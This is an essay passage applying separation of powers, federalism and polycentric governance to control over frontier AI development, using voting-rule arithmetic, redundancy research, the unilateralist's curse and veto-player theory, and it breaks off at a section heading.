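# Separation of powers and polycentric governance applied to AI development

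## What it means to divide authority over AI development

Separation of powers, federalism and polycentric governance are three theories of what happens when several people or institutions share authority that one could hold alone. Political thinkers developed them for kingdoms, republics and cities. Writers on AI policy now apply them to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of developing them.

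An AI system that can do most of what skilled people do might give whoever controls it decisive power over everyone else, and a single holder could abuse that power. Dividing authority over AI development is a remedy for this danger, but if it is done badly, each holder might cut corners to keep up with the others, or leave it to somebody else to prevent an accident that would harm them all.

### Three theories of divided authority

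Separation of powers gives different functions of authority, such as making, carrying out and judging rules, to different bodies. The French jurist Montesquieu set out the classic version in *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*, the eleventh book of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He argued that anyone with power tends to abuse it and push it as far as it will go, so "power should be a check to power". A ruler who both makes and executes the laws can write tyrannical laws in order to enforce them tyrannically. A judge who also legislates has arbitrary control over people's lives, and a judge with executive power can oppress them by force. Montesquieu hoped separation would give citizens peace of mind, because none would need to fear another. He also saw that formally separating powers may achieve little. Venice had distinct councils for lawmaking,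 administration and trials, but all their members came from the same nobility, so he considered them almost a single power.

James Madison took up the argument in defence of the draft United States Constitution. In *Federalist No. 47* he called the accumulation of all three powers in the same hands the very definition of tyranny, whether one person or many held them, and even if the holders were elected. In *The Federalist 51*, Madison (1788) wrote that the designers of a government must first enable it to control the governed and then oblige it to control itself. For the second task he relied on checks and balances, which let one body block, review or punish the acts of another, and on officials with personal motives to use them. These checks can make the first task harder. Montesquieu had noticed that three powers able to stop one another would naturally settle into "repose or inaction",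 but he expected events to force them to act together.

Federalism divides authority between a national government and regional ones. A standard definition by the political scientist William Riker (1964), quoted in Ostrom (1991), *The Meaning of American Federalism*, requires that two levels of government rule the same land and people, that each be autonomous in at least one area, and that there be some guarantee of that autonomy, even if only a statement in a constitution. Vincent Ostrom thought such a statement was a weak test, since the Soviet Union was also, by name, a union of councils while the Communist Party ran an autocracy. The American founders feared that a national government could be too weak or too strong. Alexander Hamilton complained that Congress, under the earlier Articles of Confederation, could pass resolutions but had no means of enforcing them. James Madison feared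 usurpation by a single government. In what he called a compound republic, the people's power is divided first between two separate governments and then among separate departments within each, which gives "a double security". He also expected a large republic to contain so many interests that a faction, a group acting together for its own interest against the rights of others or the common good, would seldom make up a majority.

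In polycentric governance, many formally independent decision-making centres take account of one another and operate under shared rules. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) applied the idea to American metropolitan areas. Reformers of the time thought the overlapping cities, counties and special districts were too many governments that together governed too little. They wanted one authority for each region, a model nicknamed "Gargantua". Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren feared that Gargantua would be clumsy and unresponsive to local needs, and that residents might wait two or three years for a new sidewalk, even one they were paying for themselves. They hoped that authorities of different sizes could each serve the public affected by a particular problem. They conceded that no community has much reason to bear the full cost of controlling a harm it shares with its neighbours.

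Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, admitted that the 1961 essay had neglected the general system of rules within which the separate centres act. Aligica and Tarko, in *Polycentricity*, included such overarching rules in the definition itself. The addition matters because many centres without the coordination to solve a shared problem are only fragmented, though they can look polycentric from a distance. The 1972 paper also counted federalism and the separation of powers as polycentric arrangements, so the three theories overlap a good deal. They differ most in the dangers they address. Madison's main worry was a tyrant or an oppressive majority, while the 1961 essay was concerned with remote government that neglects local needs such as roads.

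*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) applies all three theories to AI. It treats certain advanced systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and enterprises, and proposes checks and balances among the four within a federal and polycentric structure. This claim concerns the systems' effects and doesn't depend on machines being persons or having minds, but it is still contestable. The older question of which people and institutions control the systems arises whether or not one accepts it.

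### The powers involved in making and using a model

A developer first buys or rents computing power, in the form of specialised chips in data centres. It then trains the model using software that processes enormous quantities of text and other data and gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Further training shapes how the model behaves, and testers look for dangerous abilities and faults. The developer may then keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Running the model to produce answers, which engineers call inference, uses more computing power.

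At least seven powers arise along the way, and different bodies could hold each of them.

| Power | What its holder decides |
|---|---|
| Paying for computing power | Whether a training run can happen, and on what scale |
| Training | What the model learns, and which aims and limits go into it |
| Holding the weights | Who can run, copy or alter the model |
| Approving release | Who outside the developer gets access, when and on what terms |
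| Auditing | Which tests the model faces, and who sees the results |
| Using the model in government | Which public tasks it performs, and on whose orders |
| Ordering a stop | Whether training or use must cease, and for how long |

A company that raises its own money, trains the model, guards the weights, tests its own work and decides on release has five of the seven. In Montesquieu's terms, it writes the rules for its model, carries them out and judges whether it has kept them.

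A model gains its abilities at several stages, so control of one stage does not bring control of the others. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) reviews the evidence. Scaling laws are mathematical relationships that predict how a model's error falls as developers increase its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. But a good deal of ability comes later. Work by Tom Davidson and others, which the paper cites, examined improvements that developers add after the main training run, such as better prompts, access to tools and software that lets a model work through a task in steps. Most were worth at least a fivefold increase in training compute, and they often cost less than one per cent as much as the original training. Letting a model compute for longer before it answers also helps. A holder of the weights can therefore keep improving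 a model after an auditor has approved it at the end of training.

The power of the purse also weakens with time. Bullock and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language performance has halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, an ability that only a handful of organisations can afford today will need an eighth of the computing power in two years. Whoever controls the largest budgets can keep control of the most advanced systems, but will lose control of older abilities as more organisations become able to afford them.

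Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite an MIT mapping project that found that regulatory attention falls disproportionately on the deployment, operation and monitoring of AI systems. By then the developer has settled the design. If the mapping is right, existing rules do more to divide power over release and use than power over funding and training, and the decisions that are hardest to undo get the least outside scrutiny. Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of such a decision. A developer that sells access can withdraw it, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, and an authority that orders people to stop using the model can enforce the order only on machines it can find.

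### Division by function, by territory and by duplication

Division by function gives different powers to different bodies. A company might train the model, a public institute test it, a regulator decide on release and a court hear the company's appeal. This is the method of Montesquieu and Madison, and Venice shows that the bodies have to be separate in more than name. AI brings a new version of this problem. Bullock and colleagues note that many government agencies could come to rely on systems built on one model, which could then make harmful decisions at scale while office-by-office oversight struggles to keep up. A regulator and the ministry it watches might have different staff, budgets and legal duties and still share a blind spot if both take advice from the same model.

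When authority is divided by territory, governments of different places, or different levels of government in the same place, hold the same kind of power. For example, a state legislature and a national one might both regulate the same developer. This limits how far any one government's mistake or abuse can spread, and it lets governments try different rules. It works well for things that stay in place, such as data centres, employees and public agencies, but poorly for model weights, which can be copied across a border as quickly as a file can be sent. Harm that begins under the laxest government can also spread to other territories.

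Division by duplication means that several bodies do the same thing, as when several companies train frontier models or several auditors examine one model. The metropolitan reformers regarded duplication as waste. Ostrom replied in 1972 that agencies offering similar services may serve different communities, so the FBI, for instance, does not necessarily duplicate the work of state and local police. For AI, the value of duplication depends largely on which power is duplicated. A second auditor might catch a fault that the first one missed. Giving a second body the weights denies the first a monopoly, but it also adds another place from which the model might leak or where someone might misuse it. That trade-off is part of the debate over merging Western efforts into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) leaned against a merger but called the answer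 very unclear.

Real constitutions mix these methods. An arrangement for AI could likewise combine several competing developers, a single national body with the power to stop any of them, and state courts that hear claims for damages. Choosing between "centralised" and "decentralised" control therefore leaves most of the arrangement undecided, since two people who both favour decentralisation could still disagree about who should hold the model weights.

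### The narrow corridor between two failures

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson address both dangers in their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*, which borrows the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for the all-powerful state, Leviathan. In Prospect's *James Robinson: everywhere people are interested in liberty*, Robinson explains that the basic problem is how to create a central authority and then how to control it, which is very nearly Madison's pair of tasks. He calls a state that dominates society a "despotic leviathan" and gives China as an example. The leviathan is "absent" where society dominates the state, as he says is more or less the case in Yemen or Lebanon. Liberty needs the "shackled leviathan" between these two extremes.

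In MIT Technology Review's *The fragility of freedom*, Acemoglu says that a society too weak to contest state power gets despotism, and that one too strong gets a state unable to protect its citizens. Montesquieu saw similar dangers, writing that if a legislature went a long time without meeting, either nobody would make laws and the state would fall into anarchy, or the executive would make them and become absolute. Despotism may be harder to escape. Acemoglu told MIT News that a despotic state becomes more self-reinforcing the longer it lasts, because it sets up a hierarchy that is hard to change and weakens the society that might oppose it. That is a reason to guard especially hard against despotism, though a disaster that no authority was able to prevent could be just as permanent.

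Bullock and colleagues apply the framework to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They argue that the corridor is narrow partly because state and society both keep trying to expand, and partly because new technology can shift the balance between them from outside. They give industrialisation as a precedent, citing research which argues that a large manufacturing workforce strengthened ordinary people against autocratic elites by making mass protest more likely and harder to suppress.

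AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. It could push toward despotism mainly by making it cheaper to watch people and enforce rules. The paper gives a small example, the 2022 recall of Tesla's driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Police mostly let people do this, but software makes every instance visible to a regulator. A state with cheap enough monitoring could demand the same perfect compliance from everyone, in every field of law. Automation inside government also pushes toward despotism. If AI systems take over the work of officials, and nobody deliberately creates ways for others to take part, the paper predicts that control will pass to very few people.

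AGI pushes society towards an absent state when it spreads faster among private groups than among governments. People could use it to build financial structures and false identities that officials cannot see through, and billions of AI agents acting for their users could overwhelm regulators by volume alone. Malicious groups might use AGI to manipulate elections or coordinate an insurgency.

The paper explains how each outcome could come about but does not estimate how likely either is. Nothing in it rules out both happening at once, with a government that sees everything its citizens do but cannot restrain a well-equipped gang. The framework also fits AI companies poorly. It describes a balance of power between the state and society and counts private firms as part of society, but a firm that alone controlled the most capable system could first weaken the state and then dominate everyone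 else, much as a despot would.

The paper recommends research into how models reach their decisions, human officials who keep real authority over automated ones, competition law that takes account of AI, and trials of new institutions at every scale from the town to the international body. It also recommends technology that protects privacy. Here the corridor is narrow, because encryption strong enough to stop a despotic government will also stop a legitimate one that is looking for a bomb-maker. The paper proposes "authorized privacy piercing" under specific, well-defined circumstances, but leaves open who would authorise it.

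## Who must agree and who may act alone

Suppose that five bodies share control over the release of an AI model. Under a joint-consent rule, the release needs the agreement of all five or a stated number of them. Under an act-alone rule, any one of them can release the model without the others' agreement. Both rules divide authority, but a joint-consent rule stops many harmful acts and many good ones too, while an act-alone rule lets more of both go ahead.

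Montesquieu and Madison wrote mostly about joint consent, as when two chambers must both pass a bill. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren defended overlapping local authorities that mostly acted alone. Advice to decentralise AI could mean requiring several bodies to agree or letting each act alone.

### Two reviewers in series or in parallel

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz 1985, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986) compares hierarchies and polyarchies, two ways of organising people who judge projects and sometimes judge wrongly. In a hierarchy, one bureau passes the projects it likes to a second bureau, and a project goes ahead only if both approve. In a polyarchy, a project that one firm rejects can go to another firm, and it goes ahead if either approves.

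Let *g* be the probability that a reviewer approves a good project, and *b* the probability that a reviewer approves a bad one. If two reviewers make their mistakes independently, the chances of each kind of error are:

| Error | Hierarchy (both must approve) | Polyarchy (either may approve) |
|---|---|---|
| A bad project goes ahead | *b*² | 1 − (1 − *b*)² |
| A good project fails | 1 − *g*² | (1 − *g*)² |

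For *n* reviewers, *n* replaces the 2 in each formula. As long as reviewers are fallible, the polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

The two systems treat a project differently only when one reviewer approves it and the other rejects it. The polyarchy accepts such projects and the hierarchy rejects them, so the polyarchy does better if they are worth having on average. If a share *a* of all projects is good, and a good project gains *G* while a bad one loses *L*, the polyarchy does better when *aGg*(1 − *g*) is greater than (1 − *a*)*Lb*(1 − *b*). When good and bad projects are equally common and the stakes are equal, the polyarchy does better if reviewers are more likely to reject a good project than to approve a bad one. A very large *L*, such as the cost of a catastrophe, favours the hierarchy unless reviewers almost never approve bad projects.

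These results assume that reviewers apply the same standards in both systems, but Sah and Stiglitz found that sensible reviewers would not. A firm in a polyarchy does best to be stricter than a bureau in a hierarchy, because no colleague will recheck the projects it approves and the other firm has already rejected some of the projects it sees. In one worked example with equal gains and losses, this adjustment made the polyarchy more profitable whenever bad projects outnumbered good ones, although with fixed standards a worse mix of projects had favored the hierarchy.

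The result is a serious reason for letting several bodies act alone, but it only partly applies to AI. The firms in the model bear the whole loss from a bad project, whereas a developer that releases a dangerous AI model might bear only a small part of the harm and so would have less reason to be strict.

### Five bodies that are each wrong one time in ten

The difference between letting any one body act alone and requiring all to agree grows with the number of bodies. Suppose five bodies each misjudge 10% of the acts put to them, approving a harmful act or rejecting a good one, and their mistakes are independent. If any one of them may act alone, a harmful act is stopped only when all five judge it correctly, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%, so it goes ahead in 41% of cases. If all must agree, it goes ahead only when all five are wrong, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in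 100,000.

A majority rule lies between these extremes. It approves a bad act when at least three of the five bodies are wrong. Exactly three can be wrong in ten combinations, four in five combinations, and all five in one, so the total probability is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.86%. The chance of wrongly blocking a good act is the same under majority rule, while the figures for the two extremes swap.

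| Rule | Harmful act goes ahead | Good act fails | Harmful act goes ahead if there is also a 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 41% | 0.001% | 44% |
| Three of five must agree | 0.86% | 0.86% | 5.8% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% | 5.0% |

A single body would make each kind of mistake 10% of the time, so majority rule does better on both. Unanimity is much safer still against harmful acts, but it blocks many more good ones. If good and harmful proposals are equally common, moving from three approvals to five is worthwhile only when the average harmful act does at least about 47 times as much harm as the average good act does good. That might be true of releasing a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but not of releasing a slightly unreliable office assistant. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) treats a committee's required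 level of consensus as a choice that weighs the two kinds of error against each other and against the cost of more reviews.

The last column of the table drops the assumption of independence. A common-cause failure occurs when one event or influence makes several supposedly independent safeguards fail together. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a common cause leads all five bodies to approve a harmful act. They might all rely on the same falsified test report, take advice from the same faulty model, or answer to the same political party. Under unanimity, the harmful act then goes ahead in about 5% of cases, roughly 5,000 times as often as when the bodies err independently. Adding more bodies would hardly help if the same cause affected them too.

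Unanimity has now lost most of its advantage over a majority vote, which lets the harmful act through in 5.8% of cases. Unanimity also still blocks about four in ten good acts. It would be better to give the existing reviewers separate sources of information before adding another reviewer.

### When extra safeguards help and when they backfire

In engineering, redundancy means spare parts or duplicate systems that keep a machine working when something fails. The political scientist Martin Landau brought the idea into public administration in his 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. The article begins with a flight whose pilot landed safely despite a faulty rudder by using other features of the aircraft. Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable because it is very redundant, and he thought government offices could be reliable for the same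 reason.

Landau drew on the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown how to build a reliable system from unreliable parts. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes Landau as writing that redundancy need only grow arithmetically for reliability to grow geometrically. The five bodies follow this pattern when approval must be unanimous and their mistakes are independent, because each additional reviewer then cuts the chance of a harmful approval to a tenth.

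Without redundancy, a failure at any step can stop a long process. Acquisition Talk, a blog on military procurement, gives the example of a process with 100 steps that each work 99% of the time, which succeeds only 37% of the time. A good licence application that needed 100 separate approvals would have the same chance of success if each office were 99% likely to approve it. Landau's argument therefore supports having several routes to a useful result as much as having several barriers against a harmful one.

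He also valued duplication as a way to notice mistakes. In a passage that appears in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he argued that an organisation with the absolute minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors. The blog gives the modern example of the US Defense Department, which had been paying an average of more than $400 million per space launch and learned that a launch could cost less than $100 million only after SpaceX had built a competing rocket. A second AI auditor could likewise help reveal mistakes, even without the power to block anything.

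All of this depends on the spare parts failing separately. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a Boeing 747 that lost all four engines at once in volcanic ash. The three spare engines gave no protection because the ash could stop every engine of that kind.

Safeguards made up of people have further problems. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure. His first reason was common-mode error, another name for common-cause failure. A new guard might be the insider who helps the attackers past all the others. The second was social shirking, in which people take less care because they expect somebody else to catch the problem. The third was overcompensation, in which an organisation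 that feels safer takes more risks. For example, an AI developer might train a more dangerous model because it trusts five outside reviewers to spot any faults.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, added other possible drawbacks of a larger force. For example, guards may stop believing that they are valued members of a team, and Bunn cited interviews with guards as some evidence that this was happening at American nuclear plants. But Bunn noted, as Sagan had acknowledged, that these arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought. More guards could still help substantially.

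If sharing the work made every body in the five-body example careless, each would have to approve about 63% of harmful acts before the five together, under unanimity, did worse than one careful body that approved 10%. A common cause would have the same effect if it occurred just slightly more than 10% of the time. Carelessness is more dangerous with only two reviewers, who would be no better than one careful reviewer if each missed about a third of harmful acts.

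### The unilateralist's curse

Rules that let one agent act alone can go wrong even when everyone means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of agents who would each take an action only if they thought it served the common good. The action's true value, *V*, is negative, but each agent sees only *V* plus a random error. If *F*(*d*) is the probability that the error is no greater than *d*, any given agent will mistake the action for a good one with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). The probability that at least one of *N* agents does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

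This is the polyarchy formula again, except that *p* now depends on how bad the action is. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, the chance that at least one of four agents acts is about 50%. With five agents, an action worth −0.1 goes ahead about 95% of the time, and an action worth −2 about 11% of the time. The curse is therefore worst for actions that are only slightly harmful, unless people are very unsure of the effects. When nobody understands a new AI model's abilities well, estimates of its value might easily be wrong by as much as the harm.

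The agents in the model are unselfish and, on average, not too optimistic. But the most optimistic agent decides for everyone, and the larger the group, the more that agent is likely to overestimate the value of acting. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits in 1859. Many others could have done the same. Austin reportedly thought that a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

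The same mathematics applies in reverse when any one agent can block an action, because the most pessimistic agent then decides. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can block most resolutions. "The Unilateralist's Curse" accepts that some vetoes simply reflect national interests, but others may come from one member's unusually low estimate of a resolution's value to the world.

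They propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in such a situation should become less willing to act, or to block action, on their own judgement alone. One way to follow it is to share information and reasoning. People may still disagree afterwards, and sometimes the dispute is about whether to share the information at all. Several AI developers deciding whether to publish a recipe for a weapon, for example, could not safely circulate it widely to settle the question.

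Agents who cannot talk to one another can correct for the unilateralist's curse. Each should suppose that all the others have decided against the action, and ask whether it still looks worthwhile. In one version of the model, where the true values of actions also vary around zero, each of two agents should act only if its own estimate is above 0.54. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1. To use this method, agents must know roughly how many others could act, and they need more statistical discipline than most people have.

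The remaining approach, described in the paper as "comply in action, defy in thought", is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, because height has nothing to do with optimism. A majority vote did better in the five-agent model and came close to the best possible result. In a real precedent from 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines.

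If only those who are able to act may vote on whether to act, the result may be skewed, since some people will lack the ability precisely because they thought the action was a bad idea and never prepared for it. This seems likely with frontier AI, where a vote among companies that can train the most capable models would leave out everyone who had refused to build one, along with the billions of people who would live with the result. However, Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding a participant who intends to go ahead whatever the others decide.

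The most serious objection to the principle is that many dissidents and inventors in history were right to ignore the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret account of the Vietnam War, although most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their principle. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, treats this admission as evidence that acting alone has usually done more good than harm.

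"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" defends its principle by arguing that people may remember the successes of independent action better than the failures, and that past societies discouraged such action so strongly that the curse may have been a useful corrective. It also suggests that a wider vote that included the public might have supported Ellsberg. The historical record is a better guide to whistleblowing and scientific argument than to AI releases, because others can refute a mistaken theory later, but a developer cannot take back published weights.

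### Veto players and deadlock

The models so far describe people who want the same thing and disagree because some are mistaken. Real holders of authority also want different things, so requiring joint consent can block a change even when everybody understands the facts. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, built a general theory of this problem around "veto players", the people or bodies whose agreement is necessary to change existing policy. A president, a chamber of parliament, or a party in a governing coalition can be a veto player.

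Change becomes harder when there are more veto players, when their positions are further apart, and when each is more united internally. But a second veto player that wants exactly what the first wants makes no difference, which is why the separate councils of Venice did so little to restrain its nobility.

Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, calls the set of policies that could replace the existing one its "winset". Suppose that the law requires 15 days of safety testing before a company releases a model, and that three veto players would prefer 10, 20 and 30 days. The first will refuse any increase and the other two will refuse any cut, so the winset is empty and the law stays as it is. If the law required only 5 days, all three would accept any longer period under 15 days, the point at which the first player would be no better off than before. Whoever wrote the proposal could choose within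 that range. The player who wanted 30 days would propose just under 15, while the one who wanted 10 would propose 10.

A small winset produces what Tsebelis calls policy stability, meaning that large changes are impossible. He expects more of it in the United States and Italy, which have many veto players, than in Britain and Greece, which have one. A country with a single veto player can change course quickly but does not have to. Policy stability can also make governments and regimes unstable. A parliamentary government that cannot change policy may fall, and a presidential system that cannot solve its problems may give way to a military regime. Judges and officials may also become more independent of a legislature that cannot overrule them.

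Tsebelis argues that whether stability is good or bad depends on the policy it preserves. Many veto players tend to keep deficits high in a country accustomed to high deficits, such as Italy, and low in one accustomed to low deficits, such as Switzerland. He accepts that the ability to act quickly is valuable when an outside shock disturbs something that was working well, as the oil shocks disturbed economic growth in the 1970s.

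Rapid progress in AI may be a shock of this kind. Deadlock keeps the law the same while AI systems become more capable, so a rule that was once adequate may become dangerous. If existing law lets any developer release a model without permission, a legislature that needs the consent of many veto players will tend to leave that rule in place.

### Setting a rule for each act in AI development

When several developers have similar models, each can act alone in publishing its weights. If four of five developers decide that publication is too dangerous but the fifth goes ahead, everyone can obtain a comparable model. If a regulator must approve the release, both the developer and the regulator have to agree to it.

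Requiring national approval still leaves each country able to act alone. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone obeys national law, the country with the most favourable view of an action is the most likely to allow it. Suppose that each of five countries has one developer and one regulator, and that all ten bodies are wrong 10% of the time, independently. A harmful release would get past both bodies in a given country 1% of the time, and would happen in at least one of the five countries 4.9% of the time. That second figure would be 13.5% if one country had no regulator, and 41% if none did.

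Under the same arrangement, the developer or regulator in any one country wrongly stops a good release 19% of the time, but all five countries would stop it only about 0.025% of the time. Placing reviewers in series within each country, and the countries in parallel, can therefore keep both kinds of error fairly low. Sah and Stiglitz noted that real market economies mix the forms in this way, with many competing firms that are each organized as hierarchies. The benefit would shrink if the five regulators copied one another's assessments, or if a good release in one country was of no use to people in the others.

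The choice of rule also matters when someone acts in bad faith. If a harmful act requires the consent of all five bodies, a faction must win over or deceive every one of them. If each body may act alone, the faction needs only one and can pick the weakest.

Requiring unanimity is a disadvantage when the order is to stop. If all five must agree before anyone can halt a training run or shut down a model, a faction using the model to seize power needs only one ally among the five to keep it running. Honest mistakes would also block a necessary stop 41% of the time, given the same 10% error rate. Sah and Stiglitz make the general point that a system in which a project goes ahead unless every reviewer vetoes it accepts the same projects as one in which any single reviewer may approve it. A law that requires unanimous agreement to stop AI development can therefore look like a strict check even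 though it lets any one body keep development going.

One refusal can often block a voluntary pause among competing developers, because each may be willing to stop only if all the others do. Letting any one of five bodies order a stop would solve this problem, but it would also lead to a needless stop 41% of the time, and a rival company or hostile official could abuse the power. One compromise would let a single body halt a system for, say, 30 days, and require three of the five to agree to any extension. A necessary stop would then almost always begin, and a mistaken one would usually end within a month. The drawback would be frequent short interruptions, which might be tolerable for a training run but not for a model that hospitals were using to treat patients.

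## How separated bodies restrain one another

A rule that five bodies must all agree restrains nobody unless each is able and willing to refuse. The bodies in the examples so far went wrong only by accident. A real body might knowingly approve a harmful act because the proposer controls its budget or chose its members, or because it has nothing to gain from a quarrel. James Madison addressed this problem in *Federalist* 47, 48 and 51, published in early 1788.

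### Means and motives

Critics of the draft Constitution complained that it mixed the three powers, since the president could veto bills and the Senate could block appointments and try impeachments. Madison replied in *Federalist* 47 that they had misread Montesquieu. Montesquieu's model was Britain, where the king made treaties and appointed judges, and the House of Lords was both a legislative chamber and the highest court of appeal. Madison concluded that Montesquieu meant only that nobody who held the whole power of one department should also hold the whole power of another, and that each department could still have some say in the work of the others. Madison then went through the American state constitutions and found none that kept the departments absolutely apart.

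Separated departments need some overlap to restrain one another, because a department with no share in another's work could complain about it but not stop it. A president's veto is a small share of the power to make laws, and the Senate's vote on appointments is a small share of the executive's power.

*Federalist* 48 argues that marking out the boundaries between powers in a constitution is not enough to keep them separate. Madison called such boundaries "parchment barriers" and gave two cases in which they had failed. Virginia's constitution declared that the three powers should be separate, but Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, reported that the legislature had come to dominate the other two branches because governors and judges depended on it for their living. Pennsylvania's Council of Censors, which met in 1783 and 1784 to examine whether the state had kept to its constitution,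 found that the legislature had broken it repeatedly, for instance by changing judges' salaries that the constitution required it to leave fixed. Madison blamed some of the breaches on the war with Britain, but most on the design of the government.

Madison's remedy, in *Federalist* 51, was to give the people in each department both the means and a personal motive to resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He argued that the members of one department should have as little part as possible in appointing the members of another, and should not depend on them for their pay. If the legislature could cut judges' salaries, their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal". He allowed an exception for the appointment of judges, partly because they need special qualifications and partly because judges appointed for life soon stop feeling grateful to whoever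 appointed them.

Madison also saw that the departments could not all be equally strong. The legislature predominates in a republic, so he wanted to split it into two chambers, chosen in different ways, and to strengthen the executive. He had doubts about giving the executive an absolute veto, because a timid president might not dare to use it on ordinary occasions and a treacherous one might abuse it on extraordinary ones.

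The weak point in Madison's argument is that he did not explain in any detail why two ambitious officials would fight over their powers rather than agree to share the gains.

### A model of citizens, an executive and a legislature

The economists Torsten Persson, Gérard Roland and Guido Tabellini argue formally in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (1997) that checks and balances work by giving the executive and the legislature conflicting interests while requiring both to agree on policy. In a companion paper, *Separation of powers and accountability* (1997), they compare a constitution to an incomplete contract, which sets out how officials will make decisions but not what they will decide. Officials can use that freedom to enrich themselves, and elections alone do not fully prevent it.

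The model has three kinds of actor: citizens, an executive and a legislature. Citizens want public services and low taxes. Officials want to stay in office and to collect "rents", the economists' term for public money that officials divert to themselves. *Partisan Politics and Political Agency*, a set of lecture notes by Persson (2020), describes the order of moves in the simpler case of a single official. Citizens first settle on a standard, the least well-being they will accept. The official then sets taxes, services and rents. At the next election, citizens keep the official if the standard was met and otherwise elect somebody else.

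An official can therefore take limited rents and be re-elected, or take as much as possible now and lose office. If citizens demanded perfect honesty, the official would expect nothing from staying in office and would do better to take everything at once. So citizens have to tolerate rents just large enough to make restraint worthwhile.

A simplified numerical example illustrates the effect of citizens dividing this power. Suppose citizens together earn 100 a year and want services that cost 30. Officials value each unit of money next year at 0.8 of a unit today, so a steady income of *r* a year is worth *r*/(1 − 0.8), or 5*r*. If *M* is the most an official could take in one year, citizens must allow rents of at least *M*/5 a year.

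With one body in charge of everything, *M* is 100. The body takes 20 a year, taxes come to 50, and citizens keep the other 50.

Now suppose two bodies can each tax and spend without the other's agreement, so each could take whatever the other leaves. If both normally take *r*, each will hold back only if 5*r* is at least 100 − *r*, which makes *r* about 16.7. Together they take 33.3, and citizens are worse off than with one body because they now have to pay two officials not to empty the same fund. The companion paper warns of this "common pool" problem, in which badly designed separation harms voters.

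In the third arrangement the executive sets the total tax and the legislature decides how to spend it, so no money moves unless both act. The legislature can take no more than the executive has raised, which is the 30 for services plus the legislature's own rents, *r*. It will settle for *r* instead of taking everything if 5*r* is at least 30 + *r*, and the smallest *r* that meets this condition is 7.5. The executive receives only a small salary, which the example ignores, and wants to keep it. It gains nothing from a higher tax, because the legislature would keep the difference. If it set the tax above 37.5, the legislature would do best to take everything, and the voters would dismiss them both.

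| Arrangement | Most that one body could take in a year | Rents each year | What citizens keep after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body taxes and spends | 100 | 20 | 50 |
| Two bodies each tax and spend alone | 83.3 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
| Executive sets the tax, legislature spends it | 37.5 | 7.5 | 62.5 |

Separation helps in the third case because it reduces what any one body could seize, and because the body that sets the limit does not share in the proceeds. The second case also has two bodies, but neither has power over the other.

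Separating powers can also reveal hidden information. If only one official knows what a service costs, that official can claim it costs 40 when it costs 30. In Persson's notes, such hidden costs give the official extra rents and leave voters worse off. A second body that knows the true cost and would be harmed by the lie has a reason to expose it.

The effect of separating powers depends on what the separation replaces. Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1998) found that it produced a smaller government and less waste than a simple legislature did. Parliamentary systems, in which a majority tends to vote together, shared benefits more equally than separated powers but had higher taxes and more waste. In *Economic Policy under Representative Democracy*, Acemoglu (2017) describes a simple legislature in which three districts each elect a legislator. One legislator, chosen at random, proposes a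 budget and needs one other vote to pass it. The proposer looks for the cheapest partner, so voters in the other two districts compete to ask for less, hoping to have their own legislator included, until neither district asks for any transfers. The legislators tax away all income and, with the 0.8 used above, keep about 27% of it.

These results make elections look more effective than they are, because they assume that all voters hold officials to the same standard. Persson calls this assumption unrealistic and uses it to find the best outcome voters could hope for. The example also assumes that the executive and the legislature make no secret bargain.

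### One party in every branch

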